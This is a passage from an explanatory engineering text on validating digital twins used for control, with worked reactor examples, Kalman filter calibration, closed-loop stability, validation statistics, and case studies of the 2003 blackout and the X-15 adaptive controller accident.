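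A filter that overestimates the model's accuracy gives little weight to a good thermometer. If it instead overestimates the accuracy of a bad thermometer, its estimate is worse than the prediction it started with, which had a variance of 4. In both cases the true variance is 13 times the reported variance, so a controller that uses the reported figure to set its safety margin will make the margin too small.

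Errors of this kind can also build up. *Consistent multi-animal pose estimation in cattle using dynamic Kalman filter based tracking* (2025), which tracks cows on video, explains that a filter can rely too heavily on its model and become systematically biased. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) notes that a filter that underestimates its own errors can diverge, meaning its error stops shrinking.

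In the example reactor, this could combine with the calibration problem. Suppose the engineers chose 0.95 and 0.3, set the filter to treat this model as exact, and began with the variances above. The gain starts at 0.8 and falls with each reading because the filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks. By the twelfth reading, less than two minutes later, the gain is below 0.05. The corrections are then too small to keep up with the real vessel, where deviations grow by 5% per step. The twin's estimate drifts back to the set point while the real temperature climbs, so the twin calls for hardly any cooling.

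The readings would reveal the problem. The PUR-1 twin squares the gap between the reading and the prediction, then divides it by the variance the filter expects for that gap. Theos and colleagues give 3.84 as an example threshold, to which they add a margin. In the correct update above, the gap is 3 °C and its expected variance is 5, so the result is 1.8 and there is no alarm. With the prediction's variance understated as 0.25, the result is 7.2, which is above the example threshold. Even with a perfect filter, the result would exceed 3.84 on 5% of readings, or about once every 20 seconds at one reading per second, so the twin can also track how often alarms occur.

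### The PUR-1 twin

PUR-1's core has 16 fuel elements and three control rods, which absorb neutrons to restrain the chain reaction. Its digital control system handles more than 2,000 parameters. Live measurements reach the twin through a one-way link, so the twin can't send anything back to the reactor's controls. The twin also has a two-way link to CERVEROS, a separate testbed in the reactor pool with its own controller, temperature sensors and a motor-driven test rod.

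The twin first cleans the data, then passes them to several models. A heat and flow simulation calculates temperatures in the pool and the core. A neutron simulation uses these temperatures to calculate where the fuel produces heat, and the two simulations exchange results until these agree. A simpler physical model tracks the reactor's total power over time. A Kalman filter estimates the neutron population and relies on the model alone when measurements are missing.

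Two surrogates replace the neutron simulation in live use. One is a neural network that maps the neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through each part of the core, on a grid of a million cells. The other is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. It predicts the multiplication factor k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one. It fit the simulations closely, with an R² of 0.9988, but R² compares the errors with the whole spread of k across the simulated rod positions. The reactor operates in a much narrower band, since k must stay less than 0.0075 above 1 to keep the chain reaction slow enough to control, so a high R² does not show that the predictions are accurate enough for operation.

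Theos and colleagues checked most of the models separately, then the whole twin over two cycles from zero to 65% power and back:

| What they checked | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron simulation | Gold foils irradiated in the reactor | 6.75% |
| Heat and flow simulation | Measured pool temperature | 1.37% |
| Power model | Recorded neutron population | 6.89% |
| Flux surrogate | Neutron simulation | 3.62% |
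| Flux surrogate | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Whole twin | Measured reactor power | 9.2% |

The flux surrogate matches the simulation well on average but is up to 70% off in places, mostly near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges of the mapped region. The foils were at the edge of the core, which may be why the surrogate did so much worse against them. The 1.37% average error for temperature is less impressive than it looks, because the pool in that experiment warmed by only about 1 °C in five hours, from 26.2 to 27.2 °C. If the percentage refers to degrees Celsius, the average error was nearly 0.4 °C, and a constant guess of 26.7 °C would have done better.

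The overall error of 9.2% narrowly meets the team's accuracy target. Theos and colleagues attribute it mainly to the calibration of the control rods' effects and to errors passing from one model to the next. This figure is for power, which the reactor's instruments already measure. Operators would gain more from the flux map because they have no other live view of the flux, but that also means they can't check the map in real time.

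The models are mostly fast enough. The power model and the surrogates finish within the one-second cycle, not counting delays from encrypted messages. The heat and flow simulation has no surrogate and updates less often. Theos and colleagues illustrate its use with a run of about 100 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.6 hours they give as typical.

The twin can act on the reactor only weakly and indirectly. It can't move the control rods, but it can move the test rod, which slightly changes the number of neutrons in the core. The reactor's own detectors measure the change, and the one-way link sends the measurements to the twin. The loop therefore closes through the reactor's physics, although no command enters its control system. This is a sensible way to try out automatic control on a real reactor. But the accuracy figures come from a more modest use, where an operator requests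 a forecast before moving a rod, so they provide little evidence of how well the twin would control the reactor by itself.

### A state estimator that lost track of the grid

Grid operators used state estimators long before anyone called them digital twins. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, reports that the state estimator at MISO, a reliability coordinator for the Midwestern grid, was effectively out of service for almost four hours beforehand.

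The estimator combined live measurements with a model of which power lines were in service. MISO normally ran it every five minutes, then used the result to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station. At about 12:15 the estimator's solution disagreed badly with the measurements. A line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the model. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the five-minute trigger while he looked for the fault, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

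Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the automatic runs, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in Ohio, had tripped at 14:02 after touching a tree, and its status was not automatically linked to the model either. At 15:09 an operator wrongly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying to make the model fit until about 15:29, when the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that it was out of service. The estimator and the tests that relied on it were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

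The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on the part of Ohio where the blackout was developing. It contributed to the blackout only by keeping the estimator from working, so MISO got no early warning. The task force lists inadequate diagnostic support from reliability coordinators as one of several causes. Another was that the local utility, FirstEnergy, didn't know its alarm software had failed.

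MISO's estimator failed because two data links were missing and a switch had been left off; its equations were sound. When the model and the measurements disagreed, it produced no acceptable solution, which is a fairly safe way to fail. A Kalman filter with a wrong model keeps producing plausible estimates, so its builders have to add an alarm for such disagreements.

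## Validating the twin before it is used

Engineers have to establish that a twin's predictions are good enough for its job before it is used, because an alarm that compares predictions with readings helps only once the twin is running. A model is valid only for a particular use, accuracy and range of conditions, so they should write down all three before they collect any data. If they choose the required accuracy afterwards, they will be tempted to pick one the model has already met.

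### From the hazard to a tolerance

Suppose the example reactor's thermometer readings sometimes drop out for up to two minutes. During a gap, the twin has only its own predictions to work from, but it must still trigger full cooling if the vessel reaches 12 °C above the set point. The quantity of interest, meaning the output that the decision depends on, is therefore the vessel's temperature up to two minutes after the last good reading.

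The tolerance comes from the hazard analysis. With a steady disturbance of 0.2 °C per step, the point of no return is 16 °C above the set point. Suppose also that the valve takes 20 seconds (two steps) to open and the coolant stays at normal flow until then. A vessel that is at 14.1 °C when the twin gives the order only just survives:

1.05 × 14.1 + 0.2 = 15.0, then 1.05 × 15.0 + 0.2 = 16.0

The twin sends the command when its prediction reaches 12 °C, so the prediction may be at most 2.1 °C too low. The engineers round this down to 2 °C. They could accept a larger error if the prediction were too high, because that would mostly waste coolant, though too much cooling can let unreacted feed build up.

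### Experiments that a wrong model would fail

For engineered systems, Mertens and Denil describe validation as running the same carefully designed experiments on the real system and the model, then comparing the results. The experiment plan specifies the starting conditions, the length of each run and the number of repeats.

The length of the experiment can decide whether an incorrect model passes. Two pairs of parameter values fit the ordinary records from this reactor equally well, the correct 1.05 and 0.5 and the incorrect 0.95 and 0.3. If the engineers start at the set point and reduce the coolant flow by 1, the correct model predicts a rise of 3.4 °C after one minute and the incorrect model predicts 1.6 °C. The incorrect model is off by only 1.8 °C, so it passes. After two minutes the predictions are 8.0 °C and 2.8 °C, and the incorrect model fails because it is off by 5.2 °C. The twin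 has to bridge gaps of two minutes, so the experiment should last at least that long.

The engineers also need data that they didn't use to calibrate the model. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales*, a review of medical twins, points out that authors use "validation" for several activities, including tests on the development data, at another site and in a later period. For a twin of one reactor, data from another site can support the form of the equations but not the values of 1.05 and 0.5. Later data from the same vessel are more relevant, but if the same controller set the coolant flow, they are biased in the same way as the earlier data.

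### Measuring the error

Let the set point be 80 °C. The engineers run three two-minute tests, for which the model predicts final temperatures of 80, 82 and 85 °C. The thermometer reads 81, 82 and 88 °C. Write P for a prediction, D for the matching reading and N for the number of tests:

root mean square error = √[Σ(P − D)² / N] = √[(1 + 0 + 9) / 3] = 1.8 °C

maximum error = largest |P − D| = 3 °C

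The model meets the 2 °C tolerance by root mean square error but fails it by worst-case error. The National Academies say that the choice of measure depends on the use, and list average and worst-case error among the options. Worst-case error matters here because a single late cooling order can lead to the loss of the vessel. If the model also runs 3 °C low at higher temperatures, the twin will not order full cooling until the vessel is 15 °C above the set point. By the time the valve opens, the vessel will be 16.9 °C above the set point, past the point of no return. Root mean square error would suit a twin that estimates monthly coolant consumption, where occasional large errors do less harm.

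Routine data can also lower the root mean square error without any change to the model. If the engineers add 97 runs near the set point in which the model is exactly right, the root mean square error falls to 0.3 °C, while the maximum error stays at 3 °C. However, one faulty reading can raise the maximum error enough to make a good model fail, so the engineers should repeat the third test before they reject the model.

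Mertens and Denil express the maximum error as a fraction of the prediction, but for temperatures it is safer to use degrees, because the relative error depends on the reference point. An error of 3 °C is 3.5% of a predicted 85 °C. If the engineers measure from the set point instead, the prediction is 5 °C, the reading is 8 °C and the same error is 60%. In the first test the predicted deviation is zero, so the relative error is undefined.

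A third measure compares each error with the uncertainty of the prediction, expressed as its standard deviation σ:

normalised distance for one test: d = |P − D| / σ

for all the tests together: √[Σd² / N]

The engineers can estimate σ by running the model many times with slightly different values for the quantities they don't know exactly, such as the starting temperature. If σ is 1 °C for every test, the distances are 1, 0 and 3. The 3 is a warning, because errors of three standard deviations should be rare. If σ is instead 3 °C for the last prediction, its distance drops to 1, although the model is still 3 °C off. This measure therefore tests whether the model's stated uncertainty is realistic. A model with a very large σ can do well on it, so the engineers also need a limit on the error in degrees.

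The readings are uncertain too. If the thermometer may be off by 0.5 °C, a model that differs from the reading by 1.8 °C could be wrong by 2.3 °C. To show that the model is within 2 °C of the true temperature, the engineers need measured differences of no more than 1.5 °C. They can continue all of these calculations after the twin enters service, as Mertens and Denil show with a gantry crane.

### Stating the domain of validity

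If the engineers correct the model and it passes a new set of tests, they can then state its domain of validity. The domain might cover temperatures from 5 °C below the set point to 8 °C above it, with coolant flow within 1 of normal, a clean cooling surface and predictions up to two minutes ahead.

A list of tested ranges can overstate the conditions under which a twin has been validated. For example, tests of a hot vessel with high coolant flow and a cold vessel with low flow cover the full range of both quantities but omit the dangerous combination, a hot vessel with low flow. Confidence can also vary within the domain, as Charles Farrar of Los Alamos National Laboratory noted at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Engineering* (2023).

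This domain is also too small, because the twin has to recognise a vessel at 12 °C above the set point and the tests stopped at 8 °C above it. Beyond 8 °C the engineers are extrapolating, and the twin's predictions will probably be too low, which is the dangerous direction, because the heat from the reaction rises exponentially with temperature and the model is linear. The engineers can test closer to 12 °C with the shutdown system ready, add the exponential rise to the model, or have the twin order full cooling at 8 °C.

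Such reasoning is harder with a neural network, which has no term for the heat of reaction. The National Academies find that methods for assessing accuracy are mature for some physical models of a single component, but less mature for models fitted to data and for coupled models. They list validation outside the tested conditions as a research need.

### Too few accidents to test with

The twin's predictions matter most when the cooling has failed, but engineers can't let a working reactor run away to check them. They also can't wait for the cooling to fail on its own, because in the example reactor this happens about once every ten years, so 300 failures would take about 3,000 years.

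Even 300 tests would support only a modest claim. Suppose each test has the same probability x of failing, independently of the others. The probability of n passes in a row is then (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula that Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, take as their starting point. For x = 1% and n = 300:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

If the twin's true failure probability were 1% or more, it would pass 300 tests in a row less than 5% of the time. After 300 passes, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 1%. If one test failed, they would need about 470 tests to make the same claim. This probability is an average over the tested conditions. If the tests are a random sample of ordinary operation, the 1% of cases in which the twin may fail could include every cooling failure.

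The arithmetic depends on conditions that are hard to meet. According to Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, every failure must be detected, and no unnoticed outside influence may affect the results. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Tests with GPS available would not have revealed this dependence, however many the program passed.

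Independence is also doubtful in a chemical plant. Suppose the engineers run 30 tests a day for ten days, and each day's tests share one batch of feed and one state of the cooling surface. In the extreme case, all the tests on the same day pass or fail together. The 300 tests then provide only as much evidence as 10 independent tests, and ten passes support only a failure probability below about 26%. Salako and Zhao explain that software failures often cluster because a system's inputs can drift into a region where it fails and stay there. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can end up with even less after a long run of passes. This can happen because an unreliable system can also produce long runs of passes if its failures cluster.

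### Substitutes for a real accident

Engineers can cause a runaway reaction on purpose in a small test rig, but they then have to assume that the large vessel behaves like the small one. For heat, it often doesn't. A vessel one-tenth as wide and one-tenth as tall has ten times as much wall for each litre of contents, so it loses heat much more easily. A reaction that runs away in the plant may settle by itself in the rig. Engineers can insulate or heat the rig to compensate, but they also have to check their calculation of how much is needed. Farrar similarly noted that the loads structures bear in real use are difficult to reproduce.

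A detailed simulation can be used to test the twin under accident conditions that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. This assumes that the simulation includes the physics of the accident. If it leaves out the decomposition reactions of an overheated batch, comparing the two won't reveal that the twin leaves them out too.

Validation can be circular if a twin is tested against a model that shares its assumptions or data. If engineers test a reactor's twin against a simulation built on the same equation, the error is zero however the real vessel behaves. More often the link is harder to see, as when two teams write separate models but take their reaction rates from the same laboratory report. Validation of a surrogate is also circular if its builders test it only against the simulation that produced its training data. The flux surrogate for PUR-1, for example, matched its training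 simulation far more closely than it matched measurements from the reactor.

Simulation evidence is still useful if the engineers check each link between the surrogate and the plant. If a surrogate stays within 1 °C of a simulation, and the simulation stays within 2 °C of the plant, the surrogate can be up to 3 °C off. That error would exceed the tolerance in this example, even though each figure looks acceptable by itself. The engineers have to check at least one link against measurements from the real plant or a rig.

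In fault injection, engineers introduce a fault, such as a drifting sensor or a lost message, into a simulation or test system. They can produce more cooling failures in an afternoon than the plant will have in its lifetime. But they have to assume that they have thought of the important faults and that each artificial fault behaves like a real one. For instance, simulating a valve that sticks completely does not test the effect of one that sticks halfway and then jumps.

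### When the twin supplies the safety evidence

Some twins are used only to test control software. In *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations*, Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen (2023) argue that such a twin must be qualified before anyone relies on its results. They use "qualified" to mean that there is evidence the model meets a written specification covering its use, required accuracy, data quality and assumptions. They follow a recommended practice from DNV, a Norwegian certification company, in which the qualification effort depends on how serious a wrong decision would be.

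Their example is a battery on the seabed that closes a safety valve when surface power fails. Software manages the battery's charge, and engineers test that software on a twin of the battery. A test program chooses the battery's properties, a set of faults and any communication problems, then compares the simulated result with the safety requirements. If the result breaks a requirement, the program stops and reports the combination. If the result comes close to breaking one, the program makes the conditions worse and tries again. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the tests are no longer a random sample of real use, so engineers can't put a run of passes into the formula for 300 tests.

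Björklund and colleagues classify the twin as a T2 tool under IEC 61508, meaning that it helps to test software and can miss errors but can't introduce them. If the twin's battery holds its voltage better than the real one, software that lets the charge fall too low will pass the test, and the real valve may not close. The test can also be circular, because battery software often estimates the remaining charge from a model of the battery. If the twin uses the same model, the estimate will look accurate even if the model is wrong.

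Experiments can't cover every fault, and Björklund and colleagues accept that engineers must infer some of the twin's behaviour outside normal conditions. They therefore want models based on physics, with a justified range for each parameter and evidence that anything left out doesn't affect safety. For the rarest faults, the qualification depends on an argument that a battery specialist can inspect but that has little data to support it. Such an argument seems the best available option, but an assessor should give it less weight than a comparison with measurements.

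They also propose rules for when to repeat the qualification:

| Change | Example | Qualify again? |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values | Lower battery capacity | No |
| Injected fault | Sensor drift | No |
| Like-for-like replacement | New cells of the same type | No |
| New kind of hardware | A circuit that moves charge between cells | Yes |
| Software tuning | Adjusted charge estimator | No |
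| New software function | Short-circuit detection | Yes |

Short-circuit detection needs a new qualification because the original twin may be unable to simulate a short circuit. New parameter values don't need one, because the tests already vary the parameters over a wide range. The twin can differ from the battery's present condition as long as the software handles every condition the battery might be in. This holds only while the parameters stay within the range the first qualification covered. It also doesn't apply to a twin that moves a valve, because each command depends on the present values being right. Björklund and colleagues had not yet tried the scheme on a real case.

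### How often published twins are validated

Reviews of published research suggest that many twin builders do little validation. Bitencourt, Wooley and Harris (2025), in *Verification and validation of digital twins*, concluded that very few studies of manufacturing twins reported both verification and validation, and found no standard procedure for either. Checks after the twin enters service are rarer still. Lucio, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, cite a survey of more than 70 simulation-based twins in which only one study included any periodic evaluation after implementation.

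Studies of digital twins often don't test the twin against the real system, even when they address verification or validation. Khedr and Fitzgerald (2025), in *The Composition of Digital Twins for Systems-of-Systems*, selected 21 studies that addressed verification or validation in some form. Eleven dealt with whether the model represents the physical system accurately, eight used simulation-based testing, and only four ran experiments in real-world settings. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025) reviewed 80 studies of connected twins, of which 16 evaluated their proposals by simulation, 4 used laboratory experiments, and only one described a system in operation.

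Validation is no further ahead in medicine. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2 of 149 studies mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The review counted explicit mentions, so a study that compared its model with patient data could still be missing from the total. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* notes that the exact number depends on the review's method, but it found the same general pattern.

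These reviews cover published research, much of it on prototypes. A chemical company may validate its twins thoroughly and publish nothing, so the figures don't measure how many twins in working plants have been validated. They do mean that an assessor with a validation report for a new control twin will find few published examples to compare it with.

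## Testing the closed loop, where an accurate model can still be unsafe

A twin can pass every validation test and still make the plant unstable, because the stability of a closed loop also depends on how strongly the controller reacts to each reading and how old the reading is. Engineers therefore have to test the twin, its controller and the plant together.

### An exact model in an unstable loop

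Suppose the twin of the example reactor has exactly the right coefficients, 1.05 and 0.5. Its controller sets u = 2.1x, which should cancel any small deviation in one step:

next x = 1.05x − 0.5 × 2.1x = 0

Now suppose each reading reaches the controller one step late, perhaps because the twin needs ten seconds to compute. The controller then acts on the previous deviation:

next x = 1.05x − 1.05(previous x)

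If the vessel drifts 0.1 °C above its set point, the next six deviations are 0.105, 0.005, −0.105, −0.115, −0.011 and 0.109 °C. The controller overcorrects in one direction, then the other. The swings grow by about 2.5% per step and double in just under five minutes. The model predicts every next step correctly, so checking its prediction error would not reveal the problem.

The growth stops when the valve reaches its limits. With u confined to between −2 and 2, the temperature settles into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of about 1 °C either way, roughly once a minute. One degree is harmless in this vessel, but the constant movement wears out the valve. A second step of delay doubles the swing to about 2 °C.

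Halving the gain, which is the 2.1 that multiplies the deviation, restores stability. With u = 1.05x and readings one step old, the swings shrink by about 28% per step. The range of gains that keep this reactor stable narrows as the readings get older:

| Age of the reading | Gains that keep the loop stable |
|---|---|
| Current | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| One step (10 seconds) | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Two steps | 0.1 to 1.2 |
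| Three steps | 0.1 to 0.85 |

Below 0.1, the cooling is too weak to overcome the reaction's heat. To use the table, the engineers need a firm upper limit on the delay, which model checking can help establish.

A twin can compensate for a known delay by using its model to bring the old reading up to date. With an exact model and a delay of exactly one step, this makes a gain of 2.1 safe again. But the loop is unstable if the reading arrives on time and the twin still treats it as one step old, or if the reading arrives two steps late. Replacing the twin's computer with a faster one could therefore destabilise the plant.

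Model-plant mismatch can have the same effect. Suppose deposits halve the coolant's effect to 0.25 and the twin correctly updates its model. To cancel a deviation in one step, it now sets u = 4.2x. Then staff clean the cooling surface, which restores the 0.5:

next x = 1.05x − 0.5 × 4.2x = −1.05x

Each deviation changes sign and grows by 5% until the twin updates its model again or the valve reaches its limits. A controller that used current readings and had a gain of 1.05 would stay stable for any coolant effect between about 0.05 and 1.95. A poor model with a gentle controller can therefore be safer than a good model with an aggressive one. A loop's stability margins are the extra gain or delay it can tolerate, and an assessor should ask for them as well as the prediction error.

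### What the records of a controlled plant leave out

Engineers must know how the plant responds to its controls to calculate those margins. As in the calibration example, ordinary operating records may fit a wrong model as well as the right one. Under u = 1.1x, the wrong coefficients, 0.83 and 0.3, give next x = 0.5x, just as the right ones, 1.05 and 0.5, do. If the controller stops, the wrong model predicts that a deviation will halve in under 40 seconds, but it will actually grow.

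A running twin can also keep such an error alive. Suppose the twin aims to halve each deviation. Both models give it the same gain:

(1.05 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.1 and (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 1.1

A twin with the wrong model therefore produces data that agree with that model, and retraining on those data doesn't correct it. The error stays hidden until somebody uses the twin to answer a new question. For example, the twin might wrongly predict that the coolant valve can safely go out of service for ten minutes.

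A model's parameters are identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the data. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example of parameters that are identifiable in open loop but not once a controller closes the loop. Identifiability in closed loop depends partly on what the engineers know about the controller and which inputs they can vary.

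*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that engineers need no test signal to identify the plant if the controller is complex enough, or its delay long enough, relative to the plant. In the reactor example, if the controller applies its gain of 1.1 to the previous reading, the correct model predicts next x = 1.05x − 0.55(previous x) and the wrong one predicts next x = 0.83x − 0.33(previous x). Because these predictions differ, ordinary disturbances would eventually reveal which model is right. The delay therefore makes the plant easier to identify, although it also threatens stability.

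Disturbances can also bias the estimates because, as *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains, feedback correlates the plant's input with the disturbances acting on its output. Suppose a warm feed adds 0.2 °C per step while the controller adds 1.1 units of coolant flow for each degree above the set point (u = 1.1x). The vessel settles 0.4 °C above the set point, with the coolant flow 0.44 above normal. An engineer who plots temperature against coolant flow over many such episodes will find that the vessel gets 0.9 °C warmer for each extra unit of coolant, as if the coolant were heating it. That slope is 1/1.1, the inverse of the controller's gain, so it doesn't measure how the vessel responds to coolant.

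Standard software can introduce a subtler version of this error. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) reports that most standard algorithms in one widely used family give biased estimates from closed-loop data, though newer versions do better. The paper also reports that closed-loop experiments sometimes yield a better model for designing a controller, and can take less time. Engineers needn't switch the controller off to learn about the plant, which could be dangerous in a reactor prone to runaway.

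### Test signals and what they cost

Engineers usually remedy this by adding a small deliberate variation, d, to the command, so that u = 1.1x + d. The correct model then predicts next x = 0.5x − 0.5d, and the wrong one predicts next x = 0.5x − 0.3d. Because the engineers choose d, it is unrelated to the feed or the weather.

Suppose d switches at random between 0.2 and −0.2, the thermometer is accurate, and random disturbances typically move the temperature by 0.1 °C per step. After 100 steps, or about 17 minutes, the typical error in the estimated coolant effect is 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.3. The test signal moves the temperature by at most 0.2 °C. Doubling the signal gives the same precision in about four minutes, but it also doubles the temperature swing. It also uses more of the valve's travel, which the controller may need if a real disturbance occurs.

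*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this conflict to Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 concept of dual control. A controller for an uncertain plant has to probe the plant enough to learn about it, while acting cautiously enough to keep it stable and well controlled.

*Recursive Experiment Design* reduces the safety risk of testing by limiting how far the test signal may disturb the output over several future steps. It also studies when such limits are recursively feasible, meaning that each permitted command leaves at least one permitted command for the next step. Without that property, a test could stay within its limits for a while and then reach a point where every available command breaks them. The limits depend on a model of the plant that the engineers are still trying to identify, so the first tests should be small. For the reactor,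 a sensible test would start near the set point with the shutdown system in service, and stop if the deviation reaches 2 °C.

### When an optimiser finds the model's errors

A twin that searches for the best plan will exploit its model's errors more than one that only forecasts. Suppose it compares 100 plans that would all produce the same peak temperature in the real vessel, and the model's errors are independent and average zero, with a typical size of 1 °C. The twin chooses the plan with the lowest predicted peak, which is likely to be the one whose peak the model underestimates most. On average, the vessel's actual peak will be 2.5 °C higher than predicted for that plan. If the twin compares 1,000 plans, the gap rises to 3.2 °C.

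This model would have a root mean square error of 1 °C on randomly chosen plans, half the 2 °C tolerance from the validation example, but its error would usually exceed that tolerance on the plan the twin actually carries out. More computing power makes the problem worse, because a wider search finds plans with more extreme errors.

Real errors are rarely independent, which can make them more harmful. The reactor's linear model underestimates the heat of reaction far above the set point. If a hotter vessel makes more product, an optimiser that maximises output will push the reactor towards those temperatures, because the model includes the extra product but not all of the extra heat.

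For this reason, the National Academies say that a surrogate used for decisions must predict well across the possible decisions as well as across the plant's states. They suggest that builders can reduce the work by making the surrogate accurate only for the decision's goal and constraints. Engineers still have to check it on the plans the optimiser selects. They can run the optimiser, test its chosen plan in a detailed simulation, add the result to the training data and repeat until the surrogate and the simulation agree. A safety filter can block some of the remaining bad plans.

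The twin's control actions also affect which model errors can be corrected later. If the model is too optimistic about some operating condition, the twin will move the plant there and, if the plant survives, collect data that reveal the error. If the model is too pessimistic, the twin will avoid that condition and never collect the data needed to correct it. Good control also narrows the range of conditions in the data. A twin that keeps the vessel within 0.5 °C of its set point and retrains on the latest month of data will gradually lose what it learned from validation tests at 8 °C. Drift detection may miss this loss because predictions near the set point stay accurate.

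### The X-15's adaptive controller

Engineers built controllers that learn from the loops they control long before digital twins. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe work from the 1950s onwards on adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation. Much of the early interest was in aircraft, because the same movement of a control surface has very different effects in thick and thin air.

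The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had an adaptive flight control system. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It therefore didn't need an accurate model of the aircraft. The system flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere.

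The last of those flights, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. Starting one minute after launch, electrical arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. Soon afterwards Adams reported a spin, and about half a minute later the aircraft came out of it into an inverted dive. Within seven seconds the adaptive system entered a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

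According to NASA's 1971 report, large commands could drive the electronics to their limits, masking the small oscillation that the system used to set its gain. The system then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The same tail surfaces also controlled both pitch and roll, so using all their movement for one left none for the other.

The adaptive controller did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues list as underlying causes the untested experimental equipment and the fact that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned the pilot, Adams. They treat the controller's gain design as a contributing factor, but conclude that loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the controller off. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also examines electrical, flight control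 and instrument failures together. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that no other aerospace accident had killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give the controller a larger role in the accident in their 2008 simulation study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effect on one control surface. The original controller's gains could not compensate for this, while a modern adaptive design completed the manoeuvre. Their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with the modern controller goes further than the evidence allows, because their simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the recovery from it, and the real disturbance had ended by the time Adams reported the spin.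 The study does show that a controller designed to allow for saturation can handle a fault that a controller designed without that allowance cannot.

In NASA (2015), investigators explained the limit cycle with describing function analysis, a pencil-and-paper technique that treats a saturating part as a gain that falls as the oscillation grows. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem. For the reactor with late readings, the same technique predicts with one equation that the swings stop growing at about 1.1 °C, when the effective gain has dropped from 2.1 to 2.0. This agrees well with the step-by-step calculation.

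### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the model had the right structure and only its parameters were unknown. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that such controllers could become unstable when the plant had fast behaviour that the model left out.

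Some adaptive control rules multiply the control error by another signal from the loop and sum the result over time. If both signals oscillate at the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average. The sum then keeps growing, and the controller's gain grows with it. Eventually the gain is high enough to excite the plant's fast behaviour, and the loop becomes unstable. A persistent disturbance, even a constant one, can start this process.

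A simple rule for the reactor has the same weakness. Suppose the controller starts at a gain of 1.1, acts on readings one step old, and raises its gain by 0.01x² at every step, where x is the deviation from the set point, so that it reacts more strongly the longer the vessel stays off its set point. With a steady disturbance of 0.2 °C per step, the deviation shrinks but never reaches zero, so the gain never stops rising. For the first three hours, the operators would have seen control steadily improve. After about 3 hours and 20 minutes, the gain passes 2.0, the limit for that delay, and the oscillation begins. As the oscillation grows, the gain rises faster.

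Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited this conclusion to the algorithms as presented in the literature, and asked how working adaptive systems differed from the theoretical ones. They also discussed a proposal to keep the plant's inputs varied enough for the parameters to settle at the right values. They accepted that this could help, but warned that the tolerance it gave might be extremely small and that variation at the wrong frequencies had caused the instability.

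Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the later solutions into those that rely on such varied inputs and those that change the adaptive rule. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, took the second approach by limiting the parameter that the controller adapts. They simulated the Rohrs example, where the loop becomes unstable if the parameter's size exceeds about 17. All the signals stayed bounded with a limit of 16.7, but the simulated loop became unstable without the limit.

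The proof covers a defined class of neglected behaviour, so the designer still has to know something about what the model omits. The system can also remain bounded without settling, as it did in simulation when one constant command led to an endless limit cycle. For the reactor, capping the gain at 1.5 would prevent the slow failure described above, but only if the readings are never more than one step old.

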